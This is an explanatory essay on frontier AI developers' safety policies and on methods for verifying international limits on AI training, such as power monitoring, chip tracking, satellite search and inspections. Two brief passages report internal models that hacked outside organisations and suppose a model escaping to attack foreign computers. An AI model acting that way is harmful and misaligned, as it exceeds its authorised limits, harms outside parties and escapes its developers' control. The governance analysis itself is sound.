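In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a broader exception that let it lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. That wording was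 still in force in 2025.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the safeguards it plans to apply whatever other developers do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to alone. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), justifies this split by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

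Anthropic's change is one of the clearest documented cases of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of what it expects its rivals to do. It is not a very good example of worst-case assessment, because Anthropic was forecasting what competitors in general would do. It can buy and test most of their products, and it did not claim that any of them had a secret program. The forecast was also reasonable, given how quickly other companies were releasing models.

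A company can weaken a promise without doing less safety work. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to improve transparency and accountability, and added published risk reports, public safety goals and outside reviews. In April it stated explicitly that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). But a promise to pause matters most when a company would rather continue, and Anthropic gave up that promise before it had faced that situation.

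People disagreed about the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi presented one view, that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

The difference between the two lists is large for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. For the industry, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that neither a developer's own chief executive nor hackers who stole the system for a leading state could misuse it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious research projects on security, complete records of its AI development, and tests of its models' behaviour. These measures are substantial but fall short of that standard. Anthropic said in a securities filing in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, based on what it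 expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

### Who has to prove what

Uncertainty about a rival has opposite effects under the two policies. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before it loosens its safeguards, so they stay in place if it knows nothing about the rival. A guess about a hidden Chinese model would not count as rigorous confirmation. Anthropic's stronger commitments apply only if it is confident that the other relevant developers are being careful, so ordinary doubt is enough to keep those commitments from applying, even if Anthropic does not assume the worst about anyone.

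OpenAI's arrangement gives better protection against worst-case guesses, if the company follows it under pressure. In its own arrangement, Anthropic is more candid about what a company in a race will probably do. Anthropic's arrangement also gives rivals a reason to prove they are careful, because convincing proof would bind Anthropic to do more.

### Whether anyone has used the clauses

No developer is publicly known to have used one of these clauses to loosen a safeguard. In July 2026, Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI would have to announce any such adjustment publicly.

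In the summer of 2026 Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which was good at hacking and had weak safeguards. OpenAI could have argued that this was a high-risk system without comparable protection, and used that to invoke the exception in its safety rules. It apparently did not, which is mild evidence that having such an exception does not lead a company to use it at the first opportunity.

A 2025 California law now requires a large developer that makes a material change to its published safety policy to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not stop a company from citing a rival, but it makes changing the policy without disclosing it riskier.

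Companies can also relax a rule without mentioning rivals. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its new security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision and did not mention competition in its published summary.

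## What can be verified about a rival's restraint

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked outside organisations. According to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the two companies paused training on their new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed. A Chinese analyst checking whether they had really paused would have had little evidence beyond the companies' own statements.

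Verification means checking whether someone is keeping a commitment instead of taking their word for it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, two rivals that would both prefer to slow down may race anyway if each would learn of the other's cheating too late. Researchers have proposed many ways to check, but almost nobody has tried them against an AI developer or a country that wanted to cheat.

### Why stopping is hard to prove

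Satellites can photograph the empty launch pads after a country dismantles a missile site, but it is harder to observe that a developer has stopped training a model. The developer's data centre remains and may use as much electricity as before, because the same chips can run existing models for customers. The developer can also start training again without building anything.

Better algorithms gradually reduce the number of chips a rival needs to cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation required for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If training a dangerous model now takes 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at that rate it would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. A search that finds only large sites would soon miss such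 training.

An inspector who can confirm what a chip is computing may also learn how a company trains its models or what an army uses them for. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that solving one of these problems can worsen another. Better tools for analysing monitoring data catch more cheating but also reveal more secrets. If the two sides limit the data to protect secrets, some doubt about cheating remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access.

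Checking that declared chips do what their owner says is a different task from checking that there are no undeclared ones, and even a perfect record of declared chips wouldn't reveal a hidden site. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think inspectors could control declared facilities even with today's technology, because they could have a facility switched off if they couldn't tell what it was doing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first. They considered only what is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

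### Checking declared facilities

Engineers hope to build hardware that records how chips are used without revealing the work itself. In a 2026 report, the think tank IFP describes several versions:

- meters in a data centre that infer from its power use what kind of work is running
- secure mechanisms inside the chips that confirm particular facts about their use
- spot checks, which run a small sample of the declared work again to see whether the results match
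- a trusted AI system that reads the secret records, answers one narrow question and then has its memory wiped.

Some research supports using power meters to check whether a facility is training AI models. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, cites a study that told training apart from ordinary use by the rhythm of a facility's power draw. An operator could try to disguise that rhythm or tamper with the meter. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that totals, such as the share of computing used for training, would probably not be enough for verification.

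None of this technology is mature, and IFP says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, verifying AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort, but that is a long time when the leading models change every few months.

Until the hardware exists, people would have to do the checking. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and look for concealed rooms, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres already use security cameras. Inspectors can most easily confirm that a data centre is off, so IFP worries that, without better tools, an agreement to slow the most dangerous work could turn into an agreement to stop all of it. Anyone cheating would most likely move the forbidden work to a site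 that inspectors don't know about.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They could see things that meters don't record, such as a decision to skip a test. A company could still keep them out of certain meetings or do the sensitive work elsewhere.

### Finding hidden ones

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think this works reliably for sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs an array of cooling towers, which is unusual on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller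 ones, though four is a very small number. Satellite images also can't show who is using a building, and Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not identify its users.

A determined state could try to hide a data center under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a 100,000-chip site there is technically feasible but very hard to maintain. Disguising the site as an ordinary industrial building would be easier.

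Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. A cheat could spread one training run over many of them, which Parshall calls islands. Each island would train its own copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates with the others. An island of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American homes. If it has its own meter, it stands out because it runs day and night, while most businesses close overnight. In a sample of 796 fairly large buildings, only six used power almost as steadily.

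This kind of search has a precedent. Cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at around 4,000 sites, each using about as much as a 16-chip island. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power leaving its substations with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

An island behind a factory's meter is harder to spot. Parshall assumes that the factory must use at least five times as much power as the island to hide it, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States for an island of 16 chips. Inspectors would then visit hosts at random. If they visit a fraction *f* of them and the cheat has *k* islands:

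- chance of finding at least one island = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

With 131 islands, visiting 2.3% of the hosts gives a 95% chance. The table shows how many visits are needed to reach that chance within two years, for training runs of different sizes. Size is measured in arithmetic operations, and 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

| Size of the hidden run | 16-chip islands needed | Visits needed each year |
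|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,100 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 |

American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so these numbers are manageable. In the worst case for the inspectors, the numbers rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800. Larger projects are easier to catch because inspectors need to find only one island.

An inspector may not need a 95% chance of catching a cheat. Parshall uses a standard result, that a rational cheat gives up once the chance of being caught exceeds gain ÷ (gain + penalty). This threshold is 50% if the gain equals the penalty, and 95% if the gain is 19 times the penalty. A government that expects the first superintelligence to be decisive is the hardest to deter, because it sees the most to gain from cheating.

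All these figures assume that every visit to an island finds it and that inspectors can trust the meters. They suit a government policing its own companies much better than one watching a rival state, which could falsify its records or generate power off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply power on that scale.

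Chip accounting avoids this problem by tracking chips from the factory onward. About 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from one company, TSMC, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only three firms make the special memory these chips need, and only one makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments could track new chips reliably today. Smugglers could still divert some, and China would have to cooperate in counting the chips its own factories make.

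Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but could place only 15% of the total in particular buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a better search would find the owners of many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

Spies, defectors and whistleblowers can report where a building is and what it is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence as highly feasible within a year. Even a scattered project needs people. Parshall estimates that 130 islands would keep one or two technicians busy full time, and electricians and factory staff might also notice the equipment. Scher and colleagues suggest watching researchers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier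 AI. A state can protect itself from informants by using small, well-guarded teams. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program secret for about fifteen years with much larger teams.

Nobody has measured most of the detection lags in the next table. They are rough judgements based on how each method works, except for the two-year figure, which is the target in Parshall's calculations.

| Method | Readiness | Likely detection lag |
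|---|---|---|
| Satellites | In use | Months for a large site, perhaps before it opens; small sites may never show up |
| Power data | Usable at home; abroad, only with access to the grid | Days for a site with its own meter; up to two years behind a factory's meter |
| Chip accounting | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones | Weeks or months for new chips; unknown for old ones |
| Hardware that records use | Early research | Perhaps hours, but only for declared chips |
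| Inspections | Possible once both sides agree | Days or weeks at a declared site |
| Embedded evaluators | Begun at Anthropic | Days or weeks, if the company is open with them |
| Spies and whistleblowers | In use | Anything from weeks to more than a decade |

### How large a hidden project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The next table shows how long hidden chips would take to finish a training run if they ran continuously at 40% of their rated speed, as Parshall assumes.

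| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.5 years | 250 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 35 hours | 5 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 15 days | 5 months |

Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden site with 10,000 chips could repeat it in six days. The same site would need four years for a run of 10²⁷ operations, and it would also have to run the experiments that come before a successful model.

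Chip records and satellite images together can rule out a worst case that neither rules out alone. The chip records don't exclude the possibility that all one million unaccounted-for chips are in a single secret cluster. But such a cluster would use about 1,300 megawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce, and would be very hard to hide from satellites.

Hiding a project for longer matters less if its work goes out of date. Parshall chose a two-year limit because a longer training run would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. This limit assumes an agreement has already slowed progress. At today's pace it is about four and a half months, so a two-year search would be far too slow for rivals that are still racing.

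### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for stopping comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit organisation that has warned for years about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues, who work there, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and its main rules are:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
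- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

These limits are so strict that the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered DeepSeek-R1. The 16-chip rule fits this ban because 16 H100s would need two and a half years to reach the threshold. People could keep using existing models during the halt, which could last for decades.

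Scher and colleagues propose that the two countries find existing chips through supply records, power data, whistleblowers, intelligence and short-notice inspections. They reject voluntary declarations because they expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposed agreement. In 2025 neither government was worried enough to sign it, and the United States would have to give up its lead. Inspections might expose secrets. A breakthrough could also make large clusters unnecessary. The transformer design behind today's language models cut the computation needed by a factor of seven on its own. A country that withdrew might build superintelligence quickly, because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues also say that it is hard to predict whether the agreement would stop a secret state project, and that leaders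 might one day have to weigh the danger of such a project against the danger of ending the agreement. That decision would again depend on estimates of what the rival had hidden.

The low limit also makes inspection harder, because two islands of 16 chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in 15 months. By the same arithmetic, inspectors would have to make about 91,000 random visits a year, three times as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make, to have a 95% chance of finding one of the islands within two years. An agreement this strict would have to rely mostly on tracking chips.

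### Slowing down at home first

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI would soon do most of the research that improves AI. The letter did not define pacing, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. IFP examined its claims and found good evidence that AI is taking over more of this research, but weaker evidence of how much that will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be.

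Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though not halt. He thought that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
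2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei reported that evaluators had begun work. He also proposed a law that would require them at other companies and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

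An agreement with China comes last in the plan partly because it is the hardest step. A company can invite evaluators in on its own, but this agreement requires two governments that distrust each other to agree and to have some way of checking compliance. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order. But he also thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and in November he wanted talks with China to go together with "holding the line on export controls".

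This order limits how far American companies could slow down. Their lead over the best Chinese models is only four to five months, and a delay of a year or two would be several times longer than that. The first two steps could allow such a delay only if the lead grew, or if Chinese developers also slowed down because they depend on American models.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that governments require bank supervision and can impose enormous fines. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

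Evaluators whom an American company invites, and can send away, will not reassure officials in Beijing much. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment suggest that such doubts have some basis. The evaluators would be more convincing if a law gave them the right to stay and to publish.

IFP says the United States could probably enforce limits on its own companies today by threatening legal action, but this might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese companies. The Center for American Progress wanted Washington to discuss the pace of AI development with China immediately. It argued that the two governments don't need to trust each other, only to see that losing control of AI would hurt them both.

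### The talks and the hotline

American and Chinese officials prepared to discuss AI in September 2026, following a summit between Trump and Xi in May. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the American side, said publicly, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He may have been right, but he presented a forecast as a fact. The Center for American Progress said before the talks that it was unknown how either government would respond, and recommended asking the Chinese.

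China's state broadcaster had already suggested some conditions in a post. It asked the Americans to separate real security threats from ordinary competition, and to show that their rules bound their own companies before asking China to restrict anything. The Center for American Progress points out that the United States had restrained its companies, for instance by keeping Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. But the administration had kept its framework for these decisions secret. Chinese officials could therefore see that some releases were late but not what rules applied, which made it harder for the United States to get credit for restraint.

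US and Chinese economic officials met in New York before Xi's state visit and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the press compared to a nuclear hotline. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely, except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI.

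Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent was more positive on 10 November, when he expected a meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

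Nothing in these announcements lets either country verify what the other is doing. A hotline carries only what the sender chooses to report, and an exchange of testing methods doesn't show whether anyone uses them. The hotline could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might persuade Chinese officials that the attack was an accident, though they would have to take the Americans' word for it.

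### Impossible or only untried

People who say that nobody can verify restraint in AI may mean either that no method would work or that nobody has used the available methods. These are very different reasons for refusing an agreement.

Inspectors have no known way to prove that a country as large as China or the United States has no hidden site with a few hundred chips, or that no small team is working on a better algorithm. They also can't check what a government will want in five years. Any agreement that needs certainty about these things will fail.

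Many of the other possible checks have not been tried. The United States and China could inspect each other's largest declared data centres as soon as both governments allowed it, and inspectors would need only a list of chips and a camera to start. The two countries could also exchange chip counts and compare them with manufacturers' sales records. These checks would miss a small secret project, but they would show whether the largest known clusters were where their owners said. Secrecy on either side might make the checks fail in practice, which can only be learned by trying them.

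Companies and governments could test the newer technology without waiting for diplomats. IFP proposes a contest in which teams receive small clusters of AI chips and sign mock agreements about how to use them. The organisers would pay prizes to teams that cheat undetected and to teams that catch cheaters. IFP also wants a consortium of AI companies, philanthropists and government to coordinate construction of a complete data centre that outsiders can verify, with intelligence agencies trying to defeat its safeguards. It recommends that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, develop working prototypes of verification technology. As a precedent for DARPA's role, it cites Project Vela, an American research program to detect Soviet violations of the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.
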